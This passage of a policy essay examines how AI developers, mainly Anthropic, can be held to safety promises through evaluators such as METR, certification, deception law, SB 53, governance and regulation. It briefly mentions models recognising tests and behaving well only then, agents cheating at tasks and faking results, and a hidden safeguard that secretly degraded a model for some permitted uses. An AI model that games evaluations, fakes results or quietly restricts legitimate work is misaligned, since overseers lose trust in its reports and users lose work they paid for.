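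Mowshowitz called the order absurd on his blog, thezvi, but accepted that Anthropic was balancing safety against sales. He argued that only a useless model would be completely safe. That is probably true, but it means outsiders cannot judge from the release alone whether Anthropic waited long enough.

On 30 November Amodei said that Anthropic had postponed the main training of its next leading model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Rojas (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that the company will use the time to improve the model's alignment and its protection against theft, and has moved more than 100 technical employees to safety-related work. Anthropic said that no specific incident had prompted the delay. Six weeks could matter a great deal in such a fast-moving industry, but its commitment to safety will be tested more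 severely in January if the work isn't finished and its rivals have kept going.

### Does believing in safety make a company more ruthless?

Ben Thompson, who writes the business newsletter Stratechery, thinks Anthropic's concern for safety is sincere. In *Anthropic's Safety Superpower*, from June, he argues that this sincerity is what makes the company so effective in business.

Thompson argues that cheaper models soon catch up with the best ones, so to stay profitable, a leading developer needs to control the software people work in, collect data on how they use it, and avoid helping its competitors. He thinks Anthropic is doing all three and citing safety each time. When Anthropic began keeping business customers' data for 30 days, for example, he predicted that it would eventually train on the data unless many customers left.

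His most striking example is a safeguard that Anthropic hid from users. When Anthropic released Fable 5, its software made the model less useful to people trying to build leading language models of their own. Anthropic said it didn't want to speed up developers who might have weaker safeguards, and estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of use. It soon changed the policy so that Fable openly passed such requests to Opus 4.8.

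Thompson thinks such a policy would come naturally to a company that believed only it could be trusted with powerful AI. Reece (2026) quotes another passage, in which Thompson calls Fable's limits a "hard-nosed but understandable business decision" and says Anthropic's supporters see them as a regrettable safety decision. Because Anthropic's staff believe the safety reasons, he argues, they don't fight over decisions that are also profitable. At OpenAI, by contrast, staff fought over the company's direction and many left for Anthropic. He compares Anthropic to Apple, which he says presents whatever serves its interests as good for its users, often correctly.

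The hidden safeguard was a serious mistake for a company that competes on trust. Customers were paying for a model that Anthropic had deliberately made worse at some tasks, and they had no way of knowing. The safeguard also supported the Pentagon's fear that Anthropic might quietly alter Claude to get its way. The appeals court accepted a similar fear in September.

But Thompson's account fits the decisions that helped Anthropic's business much better than those that hurt it. If the company could always persuade itself that the profitable choice was the safe one, it should have found it easy to accept the Pentagon's terms. It could have argued that the military would be safer with a careful supplier than a careless one. It had used a similar argument that same week to justify dropping its promise to pause, but it didn't use this one to justify accepting the Pentagon's terms.

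Events so far have also gone against Thompson's prediction about data. Since September, Anthropic has been moving towards letting businesses keep the monitoring data in their own cloud accounts, which makes it harder to train on. Customers' objections had a lot to do with this change, so it is clearer evidence of customers' power than of Anthropic's restraint. Restrictions on building rival models can also drive customers away. The AI researcher Andrew Ng writes in *Open Platforms Beat Power Plays* that these restrictions helped push businesses to look for AI that nobody else can switch off.

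Thompson had earlier criticised Anthropic for resisting the Pentagon at all. The podcaster Rob Wiblin calls his criticism the most influential version of the argument that the company was naive. Wiblin also answers the charge that people who want governments to control AI are hypocritical if they applaud a company for defying one. He says someone can support a process as a general rule and still object when it would produce a harmful result.

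Thompson's deeper worry is harder to answer, because outsiders can't enforce a sincere belief. In the same week, Anthropic's leaders kept two limits that threatened to cost them billions and withdrew a promise to pause that had so far cost them little. They defended both decisions as right for safety. Someone relying on their convictions would have had no good way to tell in advance which commitments they would keep.

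## What can hold a company to its promise when customers cannot?

Customers can't punish a breach they don't see, and most seem to stay even when they see one. A company may also break a promise because it is losing sales to a rival that never made the same promise. Outside evaluators can make a breach easier to see, and courts and owners can punish the company for it. Regulation or an agreement among developers can remove the advantage a rival gains by promising less.

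### Certifying what buyers can't see

In Akerlof's "market for lemons", a careful company can fail even when its customers want what it sells. Suppose half the suppliers of AI systems are careful. A business would pay $120 a year per user for a careful supplier's system and $60 for a careless one's, but it can't tell them apart, so it offers $90 for either. If a careful system costs $100 per user to supply, careful suppliers lose $10 per user and leave the market. Once businesses realise this, they offer only $60.

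An inspector could fix this market by certifying careful suppliers for, say, $10 per user. Those suppliers would then spend $110 per user and could charge up to $120.

Papakonstantinou and colleagues want independent certification to hold AI companies to their promises, as it already does for companies in health care and security. They argue that a company's own safety team is no substitute, because the company can shrink or dissolve the team while outsiders see little of what is happening. Meta has disbanded its Responsible AI team, and Microsoft has closed its Ethics & Society division.

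Papakonstantinou and colleagues also think most existing tests measure the wrong thing. Developers test a model before release, but the harm it does depends on who uses it, for what, and under whose supervision. Models are also getting better at recognising tests and behaving well during them. The researchers would therefore certify systems by their outcomes for people in practice, and would ask for evidence that a system benefits people as well as evidence that it does not harm them.

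That suits a medical chatbot better than a safeguard against catastrophe. If nobody has used a model to build a weapon, the safeguard may have worked, or nobody may have tried. A certifier would therefore have to go back to examining tests and procedures. Evidence of benefits could even mislead, since a model that has helped thousands of doctors might also help a terrorist.

Certification also can't make buyers care about other people. It works in the example because businesses would pay $60 more for a careful system, and supplying one costs less than $60 extra. If a $10 safeguard is worth only $4 to the buyer, the buyer won't pay enough to cover it, even with perfect proof that the product includes it. Certification would then help only if someone else, such as a government or an insurer, insisted on the safeguard.

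### Six evaluators inside Anthropic

An inspector also needs enough access to judge whether a company has kept its promise. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) warn that outside evaluators often get limited access to models, little information and little time. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for "appropriate" access without specifying what that means.

In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had started giving a team from METR, a non-profit evaluator, more access than usual, similar to an employee's. 春夏冬's *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (2026) reports that six METR employees received company computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal tools as Anthropic's risk assessors. They can watch how Anthropic trains a model and whether its safeguards operate, instead of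 only testing the finished product.

Anthropic does not share customer data or legally privileged information with METR, and it usually withholds details of its models' architecture. It reasons that these details rarely matter for judging risk and that METR, which also works with other developers, might leak them by accident.

METR can publish its findings without Anthropic's approval. Anthropic can demand redactions only within categories set in advance, but it decides what falls into those categories. METR can tell the public what access it had and whether it thought the redactions were justified. Other evaluators may get only the lowest of Anthropic's three levels of access, where the company chooses what they see and they need its approval to publish.

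METR did the work for its first reports that autumn under older terms that gave Anthropic more power to redact, but the reports still contained things customers could not have found out. In a review published on 20 October, METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's models had posed a low risk of catastrophe through misalignment in July. It attributed this mainly to the limits of the models' abilities, rather than to Anthropic's safeguards or training, and doubted that Anthropic's methods would reliably have detected a high risk. After reading unpublished examples of worrying behaviour, METR also thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public report suggested.

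In its November *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that the risk was low but thought Anthropic's models might already have crossed an early-warning threshold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of Anthropic's report. Anthropic wrote in the public version that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2", while in the private version it gave a central estimate just below two and considered a higher figure plausible. METR calculated that one of the company's indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

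The difference matters because Anthropic's safety policy treats a doubling of AI progress as one of the triggers for its remaining promises to delay. A reader of the public version would have thought the company was further from the trigger than its own staff did.

METR also assessed the speed-up itself in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions and describe in general terms what was missing. Readers therefore have to rely on METR's judgement instead of Anthropic's, which is an improvement if METR is competent and independent.

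### Who pays the evaluator, and who chooses it?

METR is funded by donations. It has not accepted money from AI companies and refuses donations from employees of the leading ones, though it uses a lot of free access to their models. METR's *Updates* reports that it raised commitments of about $71 million in six months of 2026, so annoying a developer probably wouldn't threaten its finances. But it still depends on developers for access, which money can't replace.

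Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR has too few staff, has no authority that Anthropic couldn't revoke, and is too close to Anthropic. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of those employees. An accountant with such ties to a client might have to withdraw.

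Gyges wrote a month before Anthropic announced the terms. The right to publish without approval addresses part of the criticism, but Anthropic entered the arrangement voluntarily and can presumably end it. Anthropic compares embedded evaluators to the examiners that regulators station inside large banks, but a bank can't dismiss its examiners. Still, if Anthropic removed METR, everyone would know, including customers who could never tell whether a safeguard was working.

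Anthropic's agreement with the consulting firm Accenture creates a more familiar conflict of interest, because Anthropic will pay its evaluator directly. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Accenture's AI business, Faculty, will try to make models misbehave, assess their alignment and test their safeguards. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in such work over five years. Anthropic would prefer a pooled fund or governments to pay evaluators, but as 春夏冬 explains, neither source of funding exists yet. Accenture also earns money by helping businesses adopt AI, which gives it another reason to stay on good terms with a leading supplier.

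Auditors' honesty can depend heavily on who pays them. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a field experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories chose and paid their own pollution auditors. These auditors routinely reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. For a random group of factories, the researchers had auditors assigned at random, paid them from a central pool and rechecked some of their readings. The auditors reported far more honestly, and the factories then polluted less. The risk from an AI model is harder to measure than smokestack emissions, which probably makes independence more important for AI, because a friendly evaluator has more room to interpret results in the company's favor.

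Anthropic has promised to propose by 15 December how governments could support embedded evaluators, including their funding and independence, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Irene Solaiman, policy chief of the AI company Hugging Face, told a conference in October that giving evaluators access isn't enough, because evaluators who use different methods produce results that nobody can compare.

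### A comparison buyers could read

Buyers could compare suppliers more easily if one independent organisation ran the same test on every leading model and published the scores. Suppose it measured how often AI agents cheat at their tasks and found that one model cheated in 1% of runs and another in 5%. A business that gave each model 1,000 similar tasks could expect about ten cases of cheating from the first and 50 from the second.

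Businesses would have a selfish reason to read these scores, because an agent that fakes its results cheats the customer first. Cheating may also be an early sign of behaviour that could endanger other people, so a buyer who avoids it may protect them too. But agents could cheat at quite different rates in ordinary work, and a developer might train its next model to do well on that test. The test also measures only what a model does, so it can't show whether the developer kept a promise about security or would delay a dangerous release.

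### When a safety claim is false

Deception law can make a breach more visible and more expensive. The details vary between American states, but a company generally may not make a claim likely to mislead a reasonable customer about something relevant to the purchase. A state's attorney general can sue even if no customer has left, and often doesn't have to prove that the company meant to mislead. In October 2026 eight US states sued OpenAI, a far more direct threat than a boycott that most users ignored.

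Deception law works best on statements of fact. If a company tells customers that it tests every model for dangerous abilities before release, a court can make it hand over the records. A general claim to take safety seriously gives a court little to examine. Promises about the future are even harder to enforce. A promise is deceptive if the company never meant to keep it or knew it couldn't. But if the company made the promise sincerely and openly withdrew it two years later, it may not have deceived anyone, so deception law gives people much less protection.

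What customers care about may also matter. OpenAI's promise to give a fifth of its computing power to safety research was specific, but a court might doubt that it influenced many people's choice of chatbot. A claim about the privacy of customers' conversations would be easier to connect to a purchase.

Penalties can hold a company to its promise when few customers would leave over a breach. In the earlier example, where the promise costs $10 per customer a year and only 5% of customers leave after a breach, the company needed a yearly profit of $210 per customer to keep its word. If it also expected to pay a penalty of $100 per customer for a breach, it would need only $10.

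### What California requires

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies regardless of what buyers care about. It requires companies that develop the most powerful models and have more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The law defines this roughly as the risk that a model contributes to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The framework must explain how the company decides that a model has become dangerous, what safeguards it uses, how it protects models from theft and how it uses outside evaluators.

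The company must then follow its framework. It can change the framework but must publish any important change, with its reasons, within 30 days. SB 53 also forbids materially false statements about catastrophic risk, unless the company made them reasonably and in good faith. Developers must report serious safety incidents to the state, and they may not punish employees who report certain dangers. That protection could matter a great deal, because the public learned only from insiders that OpenAI had apparently not kept its promise about computing power.

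SB 53 makes some breaches easier to discover and adds a penalty for them. But the maximum is $1 million per violation, and only the state's attorney general can seek it. For a company with 10 million customers, that is 10 cents per customer, and even 100 violations would cost at most $10 per customer. The embarrassment of losing such a case would probably hurt the company more than the fine.

The law also does little to ease competitive pressure from rivals, because each company writes its own framework. A developer that promises only modest safeguards can comply more cheaply than one that promises strong ones.

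### Would liability lead companies to promise less?

A company that can be sued over its promises has a reason to make fewer of them. Suppose a promise would bring in an extra $5 per customer, and the company sees a 10% chance of having to break it. If breaking the promise costs $40 per customer in penalties, the expected cost is $4 and the promise is worth making. If the penalty is $60, the expected cost is $6 and the company would rather say nothing. Larger penalties therefore discourage some promises but make the rest more believable.

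Companies can also keep ambitious promises out of the documents that bind them, as Anthropic does by putting its additional commitments in its voluntary safety policy. There may be good reasons for this, including the need to satisfy several governments at once, but it limits what a regulator can enforce. Anthropic still can't make false statements about catastrophic risk in the voluntary policy, because the ban on them isn't confined to the required framework.

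Holden Karnofsky argues that an ambitious public goal helps a company get difficult work done even when it can't guarantee success. If he is right, fewer promises would be a loss, but companies could keep the benefit by clearly separating goals from guarantees. They would make fewer impressive guarantees, and customers could rely on those that remained.

A law that punishes only broken promises favours the company that promises least. SB 53 partly prevents companies from staying silent by requiring every large developer to address the same subjects. But it sets no minimum level of safety, so a company can still make weak commitments.

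### What the owners can enforce

Anthropic's legal form gives its directors more freedom to keep a costly promise. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a company whose charter commits it to a public purpose as well as profit. Willison (2026) quotes that purpose, which is to develop advanced AI responsibly and "for the long term benefit of humanity". Under Delaware law, the directors must balance it against shareholders' financial interests and the interests of other people the company affects. A shareholder who complained that refusing the Pentagon's terms had cost money would therefore have a weak case.

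The same law gives the public very little power to make the directors act. Someone harmed by an AI model can't sue the directors for neglecting the company's purpose. Only shareholders can, and they need at least 2% of the shares or, in a listed company, shares worth $2 million if that is less. Those shareholders may be the people who gain most if the company breaks its promise.

Delaware also requires a public benefit corporation to report to its shareholders at least every two years on how well it has served its purpose. Anthropic produced a Public Benefit Report in 2026. Such reports can help readers notice when a company changes course, but the law lets the board set its own standards for measuring success and doesn't require an outside audit.

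OpenAI's business has been a public benefit corporation since 2025, and a non-profit foundation controls it. Public benefit status hasn't stopped OpenAI from selling advertisements, and it wasn't designed to. A company can also give up that status. CNBC reported in 2025 that Elon Musk's xAI had done so by May 2024 without announcing it.

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is another safeguard. Anthropic (2026) describes it as an independent body meant to help the company achieve its mission. Its main power is to choose some of the company's directors, and eventually most of them. In principle, it could replace directors who sacrificed safety for profit.

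*Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, questions how much this power is worth. Anthropic had not published the agreement governing the Trust, so outsiders couldn't tell how easily shareholders might change or override it. The post asks the company to publish the agreement and promise to announce any changes. It allows that the Trust might become a strong check if shareholders' power over it is more limited than it could be. Anthropic has acknowledged that a large enough majority of shareholders can change the Trust's powers without its members' consent. But the Trust has used its main power since the post appeared, for example by choosing Netflix co-founder Reed Hastings as a director in 2025.

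A critique summarised in *What could be more topical on the EAF*, a discussion on the same forum, goes further. It concludes from Anthropic's corporate documents and behaviour that the company's real purpose is commercial and strategic, and urges staff to demand much stronger governance or reconsider their work. The Pentagon refusal is hard to explain that way, but the critics could still be right about enforcement even if they are wrong about motives. Anthropic's board, which included directors chosen by the Trust, unanimously approved ending the promise to pause. The Trust can protect the company's mission as its members understand it, but they may believe, as the managers did, that dropping a particular promise serves the mission better.

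If Anthropic sold shares on the stock market, investors could help hold it to its promises, because they can sue a listed company for misleading them about something that affects the value of their shares. Customers may not care whether Anthropic would delay its best model, but investors would, because a delay could cost billions. A false statement about when the company would delay could therefore become expensive even if no customer had read it. Lawyers would look for such statements whenever the share price fell sharply.

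But investors could sue only over deception, and a company can protect itself by warning them that its policies may change. Many would also have bought the shares for profit and would press the company to increase it. Founders who control a private company answer to few people if they refuse a lucrative contract, but after a listing their freedom to refuse would depend on how many votes they kept. Facebook dropped its users' right to vote on privacy changes within a year of selling shares to the public, although that doesn't prove the listing was the reason.

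### Can rivals agree to hold back?

None of these measures stops a less careful rival from taking a company's customers. Developers could solve that problem by agreeing to adopt the same safeguard or to delay together. Each would then lose little business to the others, so the promise would cost far less to keep.

Competition law makes it legally risky for rivals to agree to hold back products, because such agreements usually hurt customers. On 18 September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that their leaders' public support for slower development amounted to an illegal agreement. The Associated Press reported in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026) that Dario Amodei had asked the government for a narrow exemption so that companies could discuss safety. Sam Altman had said safety work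 didn't need to wait for one.

The subscribers would have to show that the companies had an agreement. A company may slow down on its own, even if it hopes that others will follow. But the most useful promise in a race is conditional, such as "We will wait if you wait." This protects a careful company from being overtaken, but it also looks very much like an offer to restrict competition.

Good intentions may not be a defence under antitrust law. In 1978 a society of American engineers defended its ban on competitive bidding before the Supreme Court by arguing that low prices would lead to unsafe buildings. The court refused to accept that competition itself was dangerous. The ruling has some wisdom, because companies can also agree to be less safe. In 1969 the US government accused the big carmakers of conspiring to delay equipment that reduced pollution, and they settled without admitting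 it. If AI developers could make secret agreements in the name of safety, outsiders would find it hard to tell whether they had agreed to be more safe or less.

In November most of the antitrust experts who answered a question from the US Chamber of Commerce opposed a formal exemption, but they welcomed guidance from regulators. Guidance could clarify that developers may share information about attacks or agree on how to test a model. Both restrict competition much less than agreeing on a release date. Governments can also organise a common promise. In the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Anthropic signed in 2026, companies pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators.

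Evaluators might reduce the need for an agreement. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, each company can hold back without an agreement, as long as it can see the other doing the same. METR has tested internal monitoring systems at both OpenAI and Anthropic, so it or a similar body could in principle confirm that each was keeping its promises without passing on trade secrets. But confirming that a rival hasn't secretly sped up would require continuous access to all the leading developers.

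### When a rule helps the companies it restricts

A rule that applies to every rival can leave all of them better off. In the race experiment described earlier, two safe companies earned 59 each and two unsafe ones earned 41 each, but each company did better by being unsafe whatever its rival did. Suppose a regulator fined unsafe companies 40 and always caught them. Against a safe rival, a company would then earn 59 by being safe and 33 by being unsafe. Against an unsafe rival, it would earn 5 by being safe and 1 by being unsafe. Both companies would therefore choose safety, and neither would pay the fine. If the regulator caught only half of the unsafe companies, the fine would have to be 80 to have the same effect on companies that care about average profit.

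Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, find a similar benefit between companies that aren't rivals. In their model, a developer builds a general-purpose AI system, and a specialist adapts it for a particular use, such as medicine. The two companies share the revenue from the finished product. A regulator can set a minimum level of safety for the general system, the finished product, or both.

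The simplest version of the model considers only safety. Suppose each unit of safety in the finished product adds 4 to revenue, which the two companies split equally, so a company gets only 2 of the 4 earned by each unit it adds. Adding x units costs a company x², so without regulation each maximizes its profit by adding one unit. The table shows the model's results under several rules.

| Minimum safety required | Safety of the general system | Safety of the finished product | Developer's profit | Specialist's profit |
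|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| 1.6 for the finished product | 0 | 1.6 | 3.2 | 0.64 |
| 2 for the general system | 2 | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| 2 for the general system and 4 for the finished product | 2 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

The weak rule in the second row makes the product less safe than no rule. The developer knows the specialist must reach 1.6 to sell anything, so it does no safety work and leaves all of it to the specialist. In this example, any minimum between 1.5 and 2 for the finished product has the same effect, while a lower one changes nothing. Laufer and colleagues show that weak rules can backfire in a wide range of cases, provided that without the rules the developer would have done some safety work and the specialist would have made a profit. In one of their numerical examples, with three specialists, a rule that applied only to the specialists made two of the three products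 less safe.

Tsoy's model of the same supply chain is consistent with this. Tsoy found that a standard for finished products raised total safety when it required more safety than the market would have delivered on its own, whereas the harmful rules here require less.

In the last row, both companies earn 4 instead of 3, and the product is twice as safe. They would have liked to agree on this themselves, but each would save money by doing less, so neither could rely on the other. The regulation is a commitment device that lets each company count on the other's work. A rule for the general system alone also improves safety, but the developer pays for it and the specialist takes most of the gain.

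These results suggest that a regulator should be wary of leaving safety entirely to the companies that build products on AI models, especially if it plans to set only weak requirements for them. But both companies profit from regulation in this model because revenue rises with safety, as it might for a medical chatbot whose mistakes harm the clinic that bought it. A safeguard that protected only people other than the buyer would add nothing to revenue. A strict rule could still make the companies provide it, but they would earn less and have good reason to lobby against the rule.
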